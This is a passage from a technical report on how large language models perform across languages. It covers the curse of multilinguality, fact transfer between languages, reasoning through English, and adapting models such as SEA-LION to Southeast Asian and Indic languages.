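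That result is encouraging for languages that have 68.5 billion tokens, but Khmer in the example above has one billion. The calculation assumes equal shares and ignores repetition, so it describes adding languages like Polish better than adding Khmer or Bodo. It also predicts loss, and a small change in loss can mean a large or negligible change in answer quality.

The choice of added languages also matters. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on one language with models trained half on that language and half on another. If a model trained only on Malay reaches a certain loss after 42 billion tokens, a half-Malay model needs 84 billion tokens to train on as much Malay. If it reaches the same loss sooner, the other language helped and gets a positive score. Indonesian and Malay helped each other, as did Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese. English was among the five most helpful partners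 for 19 of 30 languages. Sharing a script made a larger difference than sharing a language family, possibly because languages with the same script can share tokens. Urdu had strongly negative scores with all the other languages in the comparison.

If training on one language improves a model's performance in another, the reverse isn't necessarily true. Across all the language pairs, the correlation between the two directions was close to zero (−0.11), though related languages with the same script tended to benefit each other about equally. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results, so the score for any one pair is less certain than the overall pattern.

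More recent theoretical work suggests that the curse isn't inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model uses to represent meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep them well organised. Going from 10 languages to 100 would then require about as much extra space as going from 100 to 1,000. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training will organise the space this well. The paper's experiments still found a curse, whose size depended on the data, the amount of computation and the method of evaluation.

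### Does a larger model close the gap?

The Qwen3 family offers a fairly clean comparison, because its models differ mainly in size. These are their MMLU-ProX accuracies, from Xuan and colleagues:

| Parameters | English | Hindi | Wolof | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 59.2 | 47.1 | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| 8 billion | 63.3 | 52.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 14 billion | 68.6 | 58.8 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| 32 billion | 71.8 | 62.4 | 26.1 | 17.9 |

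From the smallest model to the largest, the gap between English and Hindi narrowed from 12.1 points to 9.4, while the gap between English and Zulu grew from 50.2 to 53.9. In Wolof and Zulu, the smaller models scored below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so they often can't have given a valid answer. Those scores are too low to show small improvements.

Letting the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering had a similarly uneven effect. Its score rose from 51.0% to 70.3% in Telugu and from 71.8% to 74.9% in English, which closed most of the gap between the two languages. In Yoruba, its score fell from 25.7% to 18.8%. Extra capacity and computation seem to help most in languages where the model has already learned a reasonable amount.

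*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva et al., 2026) tested 27 models on 500 mathematics problems, from school to Olympiad level, in 18 languages that include Hindi and Odia. On average, the models scored 2.15 points lower in these languages than in four high-resource ones. The gap was 0.67 points in Greek and Polish and 4.86 in Amharic and Chuvash, and it tended to be wider in languages with fewer resources (rank correlation 0.65). Scores varied less across languages for large recent models than for small ones. GPT-5.4 scored 16.2% in the high-resource languages and 15.7% in the other 18.

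A gap of 2 points may matter more than it seems, because many of the models scored below 10% in any language, and a model that fails almost every problem in English can't score much lower in Odia. The scoring also counts a problem at the hardest level eight times as much as one at the easiest, so a model that solved every problem in the two easiest levels and none in the others would get 20%.

The limit of 2,000 tokens per answer caused more trouble, as human reviewers found that models often ran out of tokens before finishing, even in high-resource languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its answer in the required format in only about a quarter of its replies, which would keep its score low however good its mathematics was. GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 371 tokens on problems whose solutions can take pages. PluraMath therefore supports the claim that larger models perform more evenly across languages,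 but it can't show how large the gap would be if models had enough tokens to finish.

Small models can be a poor choice even for a language in which the leading models do well. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested 121 models on 135 questions about the Swahili that children need when they learn to read. GPT-5.4 scored 97.8%, with 3 wrong answers, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 80.0%, with 27.

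## When working through English helps

Models learn from far more English text than Khmer or Bodo text, so they often recall more facts and reason better in English. One workaround is to have the model work in English and translate only the result into the user's language. For the parent's question about a fever, the model would translate the Hindi into English, work out the advice, and translate it back. Any of these steps can fix one kind of error and introduce another.

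The method is older than current chatbots. *LLMs Are Few-Shot In-Context Low-Resource Language Learners* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and Fung, 2024) noted that translating the input had worked better than adding solved examples in another language to the prompt, especially for low-resource languages. Whether it still helps depends partly on what a model already does internally with a question in Hindi.

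### How one model handles several languages

An LLM processes text in a series of layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers, $h$, for every token. After the last layer it multiplies that list by a matrix $U$, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{next token} = t) \propto e^{(Uh)_t}$$

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied this final step early, after each layer in turn. The technique, called the *logit lens*, gives a rough idea of which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Their prompts gave Llama-2 four French words with Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur* ("flower"), without one. In the 80-layer version of the model, the typical pattern had three phases:

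- In layers 1 to 40, no sensible next word stood out.
- In layers 41 to 70, the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese 花.
- In layers 71 to 80, 花 took over.

English appeared in the middle layers although the task was to translate from French to Chinese. Much of what $h$ contains in those layers has no direct effect on the next token, so the logit lens can't detect it. Wendler and colleagues therefore didn't conclude that the model translates into English and then out of it. They proposed that the middle layers represent concepts instead of words, and that the concepts lie closer to English words because English made up almost 90% of Llama-2's training text, compared with 0.13% for Chinese.

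Anthropic researchers tested the idea of shared concepts more directly in a 2025 study published in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They traced *features*, patterns of internal activity that respond to recognisable concepts, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model produced a synonym in whichever language the prompt used, so these features influence the answer. But the replacement had to be about four times its normal strength to work, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

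Researchers compared the features active in Claude 3.5 Haiku on whole paragraphs and their translations. Overlap was low in the first and last layers, which handle the words of a particular language, and higher in the middle. Overlap was also higher in this model than in a smaller one, especially between languages with different scripts. English still had an advantage, because the shared features for "large" pushed more strongly towards the English word than towards the French or Chinese one.

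English doesn't seem to be necessary for this sharing. In experiments that varied the proportion of English in the training text, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that shared representations formed even without English or any other dominant language.

These models are therefore better described as sharing many concepts between languages and producing English most easily than as "thinking in English." But Wendler and colleagues used single words in Llama-2, and the Anthropic study used English, French and Chinese, all of which have abundant text. Neither study shows that a model represents a Khmer sentence as well as a French one. A model that shares the concept "small" between languages also may not share facts between them. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often stored a fact twice, once for each language, even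 when their answers in the two languages agreed.

### Misreading, failed recall and bad wording

A model may answer a question correctly in English but wrongly in Khmer for any of three reasons. It may misread the question, fail to retrieve a fact that it can retrieve in another language, or have the right answer but word it badly.

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built *ECLeKTic* to test the second of these, failed recall. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, including Hindi and Indonesian, and wrote 384 questions about them. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. The answer, Tobias Meister, is well known in German but hardly documented in other languages. Human reviewers checked the questions' translations into the other 11 languages.

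Gemini 2.0 Pro answered 41.6% of the items correctly in both the original language and the language tested. Of the items it answered correctly in the original language, it also answered 65.0% correctly in the other. These figures imply that it answered about 64% of the items correctly in the original language, so missing knowledge and failed transfer reduced its score by similar proportions, about 36% and 35%.

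Goldman and colleagues then gave the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash more and more help:

| Help in the prompt | Correct in both languages | Share of known facts transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| A hint to use knowledge from another language | 35.3% | 64.4% |
| The name of the original language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| The title of the article in that language | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| The article text | 94.3% | 96.0% |

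When given the article, the model almost always understood the question and could word the answer, so its main problem was recall. Just naming the original language raised the share of transferred facts by almost 8 percentage points, which means the model had stored some facts but had trouble recalling them in the language of the question.

Transfer also depended on direction. Facts from Hindi sources transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, but facts from sources in other languages transferred to questions asked in Hindi only 59.6% of the time. Indonesian, which uses Latin letters, did about as well as the European languages.

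Models have since improved much more at transferring reasoning than at transferring facts. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested 20 models, asking each question ten times in every language. If a model answers a question correctly a fraction $S$ of the time in the source language, and $T$ on average in the others, they fit the line

$$T = mS$$

and use the slope $m$ as the transfer score. A score of 0.8 means that a question the model always gets right in the source language is right about 80% of the time in another. Among newer models, the median reached 0.97 in school mathematics and 0.93 on a version of MMLU-ProX. On ECLeKTic, they found no comparable progress over time. Script mattered only there. The average score on ECLeKTic was 0.79 between languages that share a script and 0.62 between languages that don't, while in mathematics the two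 averages were almost equal.

A controlled training experiment suggests that facts may transfer even less than these scores imply. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) studies an English model that was further pretrained on Persian. Such a model could answer a question correctly in Persian because it transferred the fact from English, because the Persian text contained the fact, or because the answer options gave it away. To isolate transfer, the researchers removed every mention of the facts' subjects from the Persian text and used plausible wrong options. Very little transfer remained. Persian is a demanding case because its script differs from that of English, but the same is true of Khmer and Tamil.

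A model can retrieve a fact but fail to express it in the requested language, which can look like missing knowledge. *PolyFact* (2026) found such cases using a layer-by-layer analysis similar to the logit lens. Near the end of processing, the correct answer ranked high in English but low in the requested language. Further training that rewarded consistent answers across languages reduced the problem.

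### Translating one step at a time

To find out which failure is more common, a developer can take the questions that a model got wrong and change the language of one step at a time:

1. A person translates the question into English. The model still reasons and answers in Khmer.
2. The question stays in Khmer and the model reasons in English, then answers in Khmer.
3. The question and reasoning stay in Khmer and the model answers in English.

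A bilingual speaker judges whether each answer is correct. If only translating the question into English helps, the model probably misinterpreted the Khmer. If reasoning in English also helps, the model must have interpreted the Khmer question well enough to work on it, so the problem was in recall or reasoning. If the answer is correct only when given in English, the problem was in wording it in Khmer. A person has to translate the question because the model's own translation would carry over any misinterpretation.

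The developer should also run the questions again with nothing changed, because the model will answer a few correctly on a second attempt by chance. Suppose the Cambodian health service does this with the 180 questions its model got wrong in Khmer (the numbers are again invented).

| Step in English | Right on the new run | Gain over no change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | |
| Question | 70 | 55 |
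| Reasoning | 60 | 45 |
| Answer | 22 | 7 |

If the English question and the English reasoning mostly fixed the same failures, misreading explains only about 10 failures and wording about 7. The service should look at recall and reasoning first. It can tell the two apart by adding the relevant fact to the prompt in Khmer, as Goldman and colleagues did with their articles. If the model then answers correctly, it had failed to recall the fact.

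When no change helps, the model may lack the fact or know it only in a third language. The test requires a model that shows its reasoning. Some models hide theirs, so a developer can't check which language they used. Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model words its answers badly.

### English reasoning and English drafts

Han and colleagues tried a version of the second change on DEEPSEA's mathematics and science questions. They kept the questions the same in two conditions. In one, the instructions were in English and told the model to reason in English. In the other, the instructions and the reasoning were in the language of the question.

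Reasoning in English was as good or better throughout. It helped most in low-resource languages, and more in science than in mathematics. Gemma 3 12B and the regional model SEA-LION-v4 gained clearly in science, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost equally well either way in mathematics. This fits the high transfer scores that Bajpai and colleagues found for reasoning in recent models, which leave little room for improvement from using English.

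The instructions and the reasoning changed language together, so some of the gain may come from clearer instructions. The experiment supports reasoning in English for problems like these, whose answers were numbers or option letters, but it doesn't test whether a model can explain the solution well in Lao.

The other DEEPSEA experiment does involve writing. Models read an English article and produced a one-sentence summary in the target language, either directly or by summarising in English first and then translating. Han and colleagues scored the results with *chrF*, a simpler form of the chrF++ measure used earlier for Indic translation. It counts only the short sequences of characters that the output shares with a reference text, not whole words. If $P$ is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's sequences that occur in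 the output, then

$$\text{chrF} = 100 \cdot \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The constant $\beta$ is usually 2, which gives $R$ more weight than $P$. Three of the four two-letter sequences in "salty" also appear in "salt", so $P$ is 0.75, and all three sequences in "salt" appear in "salty", so $R$ is 1. The measure gives partial credit for a word with a different ending and doesn't depend on where words begin, which is useful in Khmer and Lao. It doesn't measure whether a summary is true.

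With an English draft, SEA-LION-v4-27B gained 4.4 chrF points in low-resource languages and 1.0 in high-resource ones. Its direct scores in the main comparison were 28.8 for low-resource languages and 33.0 for high-resource ones, so gains of that size would narrow the gap from 4.2 points to 0.8.

The way the references were made probably exaggerates this result. Professional translators produced the reference summaries from English for seven of the eight low-resource languages, but for only one of the four high-resource languages, Filipino. A summary drafted in English and then translated will resemble a reference made the same way, which would raise scores mainly in the low-resource group. Native speakers could compare the two kinds of summary to show how much of the gain is real. The source articles were also in English, so the experiment provides no evidence about summarising documents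 written in Khmer.

A small study of Kazakh and Mongolian, *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026), had less favourable results. Beibitkhan wrote 50 questions on facts, reasoning, technical subjects and local culture, and put them to eight models. Each model either answered directly or was told to translate the question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped grade the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness, and the table gives the combined scores as percentages.

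| Models | English | Kazakh (direct / through English) | Mongolian (direct / through English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 | 92.2 | 88.2 / 87.1 | 87.3 / 86.7 |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 / 81.3 | 75.3 / 79.7 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 / 20.0 | 4.7 / 4.3 |

Working through English raised the scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek by an average of 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. The five models in the top row lost about a point. Beibitkhan suggests that those five already work through English internally, but the study didn't examine their internals. They also had less to gain, since they were within about 5 points of their English score. Aya Expanse often wrote Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh, which an English step can't fix.

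These differences are small for a test of this size. Two models and 50 questions give 100 answers worth up to 6 marks each, so 2.2 points is about 13 marks out of 600. A single total also combines gains in accuracy with smaller losses in fluency. Across all eight models, going through English raised accuracy by 1.6 points in Kazakh and 2.1 in Mongolian, but it lowered fluency by 0.4 and 0.9 and made answers about 40% shorter.

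### Local facts, tone and legal terms

English is not always the best intermediate language. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) compared several approaches on ECLeKTic's local facts and on CLIKE, a set of facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested. Gains are in percentage points over a direct answer in the language of the question.

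| Method | Widely documented facts | Local facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in the language of the question | +7 | +6 |
| Go through English | +12 | +9 |
| Work out where the fact comes from, then choose a language | +16 | +15 |

Part of the benefit of English comes simply from reasoning before answering. Compared with reasoning in the original language, reasoning in English adds 5 points on widely documented facts and 3 on local ones. Letting the model choose the language adds 9 points on both. In the examples that Diskind and colleagues examined, English reasoning tended to produce a generic wrong answer, while the model that reasoned about the fact's origin switched to the associated language and recalled the details.

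For Bengali, accuracy on widely documented facts was 44.4% when the model answered directly and 44.8% when it reasoned in Bengali, but 61.2% when it worked through English and 64.5% when it chose the language. For Hindi, the corresponding gain from English was about 5 points, which could be chance because each score had a standard error of more than 3 points.

Bajpai and colleagues argue that recall from memory matters less in practice because models can search the web. Search solves the recall problem when one good document exists, but it creates another problem when documents disagree. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models a Wikipedia article in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali and its English counterpart, then asked the same question in both languages. The questions were about events after the models' training data ended, so the models had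 to rely on the articles.

When the English article lacked the fact, the commercial models usually found it in the other article, whichever language the question was in. The three small open-weight models did so 12 to 18 points less often when the question was in English. When the researchers altered the English article to contradict the other one, models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. Translating a Bengali user's question into English can therefore change which source the model follows, and the user may never learn that the sources conflict. A service that searches in several languages should keep the original question and ask the model to report conflicts.

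There is much less evidence on tone and legal terms, but translation can lose distinctions in both. Hindi has three words for "you", *tu*, *tum* and *aap*, which differ in intimacy and respect. English has one, so a model translating back into Hindi has to guess which to use unless it still has the original message. Indonesian land law distinguishes *hak milik*, full ownership, from *hak guna bangunan*, a right to build on land for a limited period. If a translation calls both "title", the model can't recover the difference by reasoning in English. Keeping the original text in the prompt and leaving such terms untranslated avoids this loss.

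### Choosing a language for each step

A developer can start with the question, reasoning and answer all in the user's language, and switch a step to English only if that improves results on the service's own questions. The evidence supports three arrangements:

| Arrangement | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Native throughout | English steps bring no measurable gain, or the exact wording matters, as in legal text and polite letters |
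| Mixed: original question, English reasoning, answer in the user's language | The model is small or weak in the language, and the task is mathematics, science or widely documented knowledge |
| English question and reasoning, answer translated back | The model misreads the language, and a better translator is available |

Bodo probably suits the last arrangement, because the specialist system IndicTrans2 translated into Bodo far better than Gemma 4 31B did. A developer would still need to confirm that IndicTrans2 has the same advantage when translating out of Bodo. For local facts, the model should first identify where the fact comes from and then work in the language of that place, or read a local document if one exists.

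If reasoning in English and in the native language is equally accurate, users can choose based on cost. At Lao's relative fertility of 7.0, reasoning that takes 2,000 tokens in English would take about 14,000 in Lao. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, the reasoning for each question would cost $0.10 in English and $0.70 in Lao.

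## How to adapt a model to a language or region

Working through English uses only the abilities a model already has. If a model handles Burmese poorly, or can't process Malayalam written in Latin letters, a developer can train it further, provided its weights are open. Further training involves a series of choices, and the early ones, such as the starting model and the tokeniser, are hard to undo.

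### How much to train

Training from scratch gives a developer full control over the data and the tokeniser, but the model has to learn everything from that data, including mathematics and code. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens. According to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the version adapted for Southeast Asia was trained on another 100 billion, about 0.3% as many. A group that trains from scratch on only the smaller amount will probably get a model that writes passable sentences but does poorly on factual questions and reasoning.

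Continued pretraining costs far less. AI Singapore, which develops SEA-LION, used 32 NVIDIA H200 chips for this stage of version 4.8, released in September 2026. Multiplying chips by hours gives these approximate costs:

| Stage | Model with 30 billion parameters | Model with 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 150 billion tokens, 3,700 chip-hours | 33.5 billion tokens, 6,000 chip-hours |
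| Post-training | 860 chip-hours | 2,700 chip-hours |

The post-training figures are based on the initial number of chips, although that number varied during the run. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the most expensive of these four runs would cost about $18,000. This excludes data preparation, failed trials and salaries, which may well cost more.

Post-training alone costs even less. It suits a model that has already learned the language but doesn't follow instructions, sounds stiff or replies in the wrong language. The test described earlier, which switches one step at a time to English, can show whether a model has one of these problems. If the model lacks vocabulary or facts, post-training alone will probably make its conversation smoother but barely change its scores on local knowledge.

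### The starting model

A better starting model can matter more than the adaptation. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, gave two models similar training for version 3. On Tamil language tasks, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 15.4 to 43.6, while Gemma 2 9B rose from 52.3 to 58.8. Llama gained far more but still finished below Gemma's starting score.

Developers should therefore test several candidate models in the target language before training any. They should also count the tokens each one needs for typical text and check that its licence allows the intended use. A model that is strong in English can be a poor choice. For example, Nemotron 3 Nano, the smaller starting model for version 4.8, did barely better than chance in Burmese.

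Testing methods on small models first reduces the risk of an expensive mistake. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes how the SEA-LION team tested methods on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters before training the 27-billion-parameter version. A large model may respond differently to the same settings, so small trials are better for rejecting bad settings than for predicting final scores.

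### Natural or translated text

The developer next chooses what text to train the model on. Text originally written in the language shows how people write and contains local facts, but there may be too little of it. Translation can produce far more text, on subjects the developer can choose.

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, by NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, compares the two in continued pretraining. Each run started from a Nemotron Nano model and used 100 billion tokens, of which 45 billion were Indic and the rest came from Nemotron's usual mixture of English web text, code, mathematics and other material. The table gives average accuracy in ten Indic languages and English on the original version of MILU, the Indian exam benchmark.

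| Indic text used in training | MILU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.1 |
| Wikipedia and related sites, translated from English | 60.8 |
| Web pages and PDFs from FineWeb2 and FinePDFs | 61.7 |
| Web text from Sangraha, an open Indic collection | 62.0 |
| Both natural sources | 62.1 |
| Both natural sources and the translations | 63.3 |

The choice of corpus changed scores by only 2.5 points, while every run scored at least 13 points above the starting model. Indic text may not account for all of that rise. The researchers took the starting model from the last phase of pretraining, in which developers gradually make the parameter adjustments smaller. Shrinking the adjustments usually improves a model whatever text it is trained on, and the researchers did not do a comparison run without Indic text.

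Translated text alone did slightly worse than natural text alone, but the best mixture included translated text. The shares of the other sources changed too. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat ran each setting only once, so a difference of about a point could be due to chance.

They then tested their own translations of English documents, which they made with Gemma 4 31B. Besides MILU, they used translated versions of MMLU-Pro (difficult knowledge questions), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (school arithmetic).

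| Training text | MILU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.4 | 29.3 | 53.7 | 40.4 |
| Public natural and translated text | 63.2 | 40.2 | 84.2 | 67.7 |
| Natural text and new translations | 64.5 | 41.8 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| The same, with some translations Romanised | 64.3 | 42.0 | 87.3 | 75.1 |

(The starting model's MILU score differs between the paper's tables, so scores are only comparable within a table.)

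The new translations added 8 points in arithmetic but only 1.3 on MILU, which mostly consists of questions from India. One likely reason is that about 40% of their source material was question-and-answer text and at least a tenth was mathematics, whereas the older translations came from Wikipedia and its sister sites. Translated text can teach a model to solve problems in Malayalam, but it can't teach it facts about Kerala that aren't in the English documents.

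A developer may not need a huge translated corpus. In separate runs for two languages, the researchers varied how much translated text was available and kept the training budget at 45 billion Indic tokens:

| Translated text available | Punjabi MILU | Punjabi GSM8K | Malayalam MILU | Malayalam GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (web text only) | 59.1 | 66.7 | 59.7 | 69.2 |
| 10 billion tokens | 63.1 | 78.2 | 62.3 | 76.5 |
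| 30 billion tokens | 65.8 | 79.8 | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| 50 billion tokens | not tested | not tested | 64.0 | 78.5 |

The first 10 billion tokens brought most of the gain in arithmetic. The runs may also have differed in repetition and in their mix of sources, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. Still, the result is a reason to try 10 billion tokens before paying for 50 billion.

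Translating text can easily take more compute than training on it. After NVIDIA and AI4Bharat optimised translation, it took about 335 chip-hours per billion English tokens. Ten billion tokens of Malayalam correspond to roughly 6 billion in English, which would take around 2,000 chip-hours, not counting checking. At the same rate, the 1,426 billion English tokens that went into the corpus for the 12 larger languages would take about 480,000 chip-hours.

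Bad translations are hard to catch automatically. Gemma graded its own output from 0 to 100, and documents scoring at least 75 entered the corpus. On the first attempt, 93% of the Hindi material passed but only 57% of the Kannada. Some rejected Kannada documents contained Korean words. The grader was worst at detecting omissions and leftover English. A change in the instructions cut the number of wrongly converted digits in formulas and code from 1,012 to 607, but the average grade rose only from 96.0 to 96.1. Native speakers should read samples from each language and each type of source, because an overall grade can hide a fault concentrated in one of them.

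Natural text can also help less than expected if the model has already trained on it. Google DeepMind reports that new Indonesian text improved SEA-LION more than public text that Gemma 3 had probably seen in its original training. For a well-documented language, a smaller collection of local books or transcripts may therefore help more than a large amount of web text the model has probably already seen.

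### Native and Romanised script

Training in a language's own script does not necessarily teach a model to read the language in Latin letters. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat gave models trained on Malayalam the same kinds of questions in Romanised form:

| Training text | Romanised MILU | Romanised GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.3 | 19.6 |
| Web text | 45.7 | 21.9 |
| Web text and translations in Malayalam script | 47.0 | 30.1 |
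| Web text and Romanised translations | 64.4 | 73.1 |

The model trained on Malayalam script solved 78.5% of the arithmetic problems in that script, but only 30.1% when they were Romanised, which is how many people type Malayalam. The recipe that included Romanised text reached 73.1% on the Romanised problems.

The two recipes also differed in other ways, so the 43-point difference does not measure the effect of script alone. However, it is much larger than the differences between corpora in the native-script tests, so the Romanised text is the most plausible main cause.

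Adding Romanised text to the training data seems to have little effect on performance in native scripts. In the multilingual run that included Romanised translations, they replaced 5 billion of the 100 billion training tokens, and scores in the native scripts changed by at most 0.6 points. The researchers produced the Romanised text by translating into the native script first and then converting it. When a model translated directly from English into Romanised text, the output contained more invented content and more words left in English.

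The model might do worse on real messages, because Gemma generated the Romanised training text and its spellings are probably more regular than people's. A developer should add real messages to the training data where users consent, and test the model on others it hasn't seen.

### How much English to keep

Training a model on new text can erase skills it learned earlier, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. Developers usually protect against this with *replay*, which mixes text like the original training data into the new data. Replay uses some of the training compute, so developers have to decide how much English, code and mathematics to include.

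NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested training mixes with 10%, 20% and 30% Indic data in runs of 200 billion tokens. The table shows the mean score on the four Indic tests and the change from the starting model on three English tests.

| Indic share | Mean of Indic tests | English programming (BigCodeBench) | English arithmetic (GSM8K) | English common sense (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.5 | | | |
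| 10% (20 billion tokens) | 63.1 | +13.4 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| 20% (40 billion tokens) | 64.6 | +14.3 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| 30% (60 billion tokens) | 65.6 | +11.7 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Tripling the Indic share added only 2.5 points to the Indic mean, so a developer who needs the model mainly for English could choose a 10% Indic share and still get most of the measured benefit. Some of that benefit may again come from further training of any kind.

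Six of the 12 English measures fell below the starting model at all three Indic shares, so the paper's conclusion that the training did no measurable harm to English is too favourable. However, the losses were at most 2.6 points, and no measure fell steadily as the Indic share rose. Arithmetic lost least at 30%. One run per setting is too few to tell a small real loss from chance, but these results give no reason to think that 30% harms English more than 10%.

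A share of replay data that works for one model may not suit another. Ng and colleagues ran small trials of 10 billion tokens each, then chose 55% regional languages (in which they counted Mandarin), 25% English and 20% code for their full run of 200 billion. Too little replay will lower scores in English, mathematics or programming during training, so developers should test these at regular intervals as well as at the end.

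### Whether to extend the vocabulary

Developers have to choose the vocabulary before the main training run, because new tokens need training too. Keeping the old tokeniser is simpler. AI Singapore kept Nemotron's for SEA-LION version 4.8, although it used about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser. At that rate, 10 billion training tokens of Tamil contain as much text as 2 billion did with the earlier tokeniser.

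Earlier projects for the region took other approaches. Alibaba researchers built the first SeaLLMs by further training Llama 2 with an extended vocabulary. Sailor started from Qwen1.5 and used *BPE-dropout*, which randomly skips some of the tokeniser's merges during training, so the model sees the same word split in several ways and becomes less sensitive to any one split. Ng and colleagues adopted this method from Sailor, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens users pay for.

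AI Singapore attributes some of the weak results in Tamil and Burmese to the tokeniser. That may be right, but large gains are possible even with an inefficient tokeniser. The larger version 4.8 model also kept its original tokeniser, and its Tamil score still rose from 21.8 to 56.4.

It is reasonable to keep the tokeniser if token counts in the target language are acceptable, as the SEA-LION team found with Gemma 3. If they are several times higher than in English, extending the tokeniser may save more in running costs than it adds in training costs, provided there is enough text to train the new tokens. Meister and colleagues' models probably had too little Tamil text. Replacing the whole tokeniser is a much bigger step, which Google DeepMind says requires a complete pretraining run.

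### Restoring instruction following

Continued pretraining teaches a model to continue documents, so it can make the model worse at following instructions. Llama 3.1 8B started at 77.0 on IFEval, an English test of instruction following. Judging from figures reported by Ng and colleagues, it fell to about 59 after continued pretraining, even though they started from the post-trained version and mixed English text back into the training data. A developer would see replies that ignore a length limit or continue the question instead of answering it.

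Ng and colleagues repaired the damage in stages. They first trained the model on about 9.5 million instructions with answers, mostly in English and focused on reasoning, mathematics and code. They then trained it on another 7.3 million, including 5 million in Southeast Asian languages that larger models had written. They also used preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

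Between these stages they used *model merging*, which combines the parameters of related models. In its simplest form, if $\theta_0$ is a shared base model and $\theta_i$ are versions trained from it, the merged parameters are

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

where $\lambda_i$ sets how much of each version's change to keep. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the base, 0.58 in a version trained on Thai and 0.46 in one trained on instructions. With both $\lambda$ values at 0.5, the merged parameter is 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.52. Merging needs hardly any computation compared with training, but the models must have the same structure and, in practice, a common ancestor. Ng and colleagues used more elaborate versions of this method.

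Each stage helped some skills and harmed others:

| Llama version | Tamil language tasks | Indonesian instructions | Indonesian conversation | English instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original post-trained model | 15.4 | 77.1 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
| After English instructions | 27.5 | 69.5 | 42.7 | 62.9 |
| After regional instructions | 44.8 | 77.1 | 50.9 | 78.8 |
| After first merge | 46.6 | 81.9 | 57.0 | 76.2 |
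| After merging in other assistants | 35.4 | 87.6 | 56.4 | 82.6 |
| After preference training | 26.4 | 82.9 | 68.2 | 75.8 |
| Final merge | 43.6 | 84.8 | 62.7 | 80.4 |

Preference training raised the Indonesian conversation score by almost 12 points, but the Tamil score fell by 9. A team that looked only at conversation would have released that version. The final merge gave up some of the gain in conversation and recovered most of the lost Tamil. (The averages in the paper are a poor guide here. The first Gemma stage is worse than the original Gemma on all ten listed scores, yet has a higher average.)

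More recent SEA-LION versions rely on *distillation*, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". For version 4.8, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher gave its probabilities for each next token. Training then reduced the difference between the student's probabilities $p_S$ and the teacher's $p_T$:

$$D(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_t p_S(t)\log\frac{p_S(t)}{p_T(t)}$$

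The student model writes the answers during training, and the penalty is large when it gives a high probability to a token that the teacher model gives a low probability. This corrects mistakes the student actually makes. But if the teacher writes stiff Burmese, the student will learn to do the same, so native speakers should check the teacher's writing first.

Restoring an adapted model's helpfulness doesn't automatically restore its refusals of dangerous requests. The model page for an earlier AI Singapore release, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, warns that the model has had no safety alignment and tells developers to do their own. Anyone who adapts a model should repeat the safety tests in every language it will serve.

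### How SEA-LION changed

The SEA-LION project has used most of these methods in about three years. It dates from 2023 and is one of two model families in a S$70 million national programme, according to Tan's *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (2025). The table combines the version list in AI Singapore's *SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network)* (2024) with later releases, including the one described in AI Singapore's *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B* (2025).

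| Version | Starting model | Main method |
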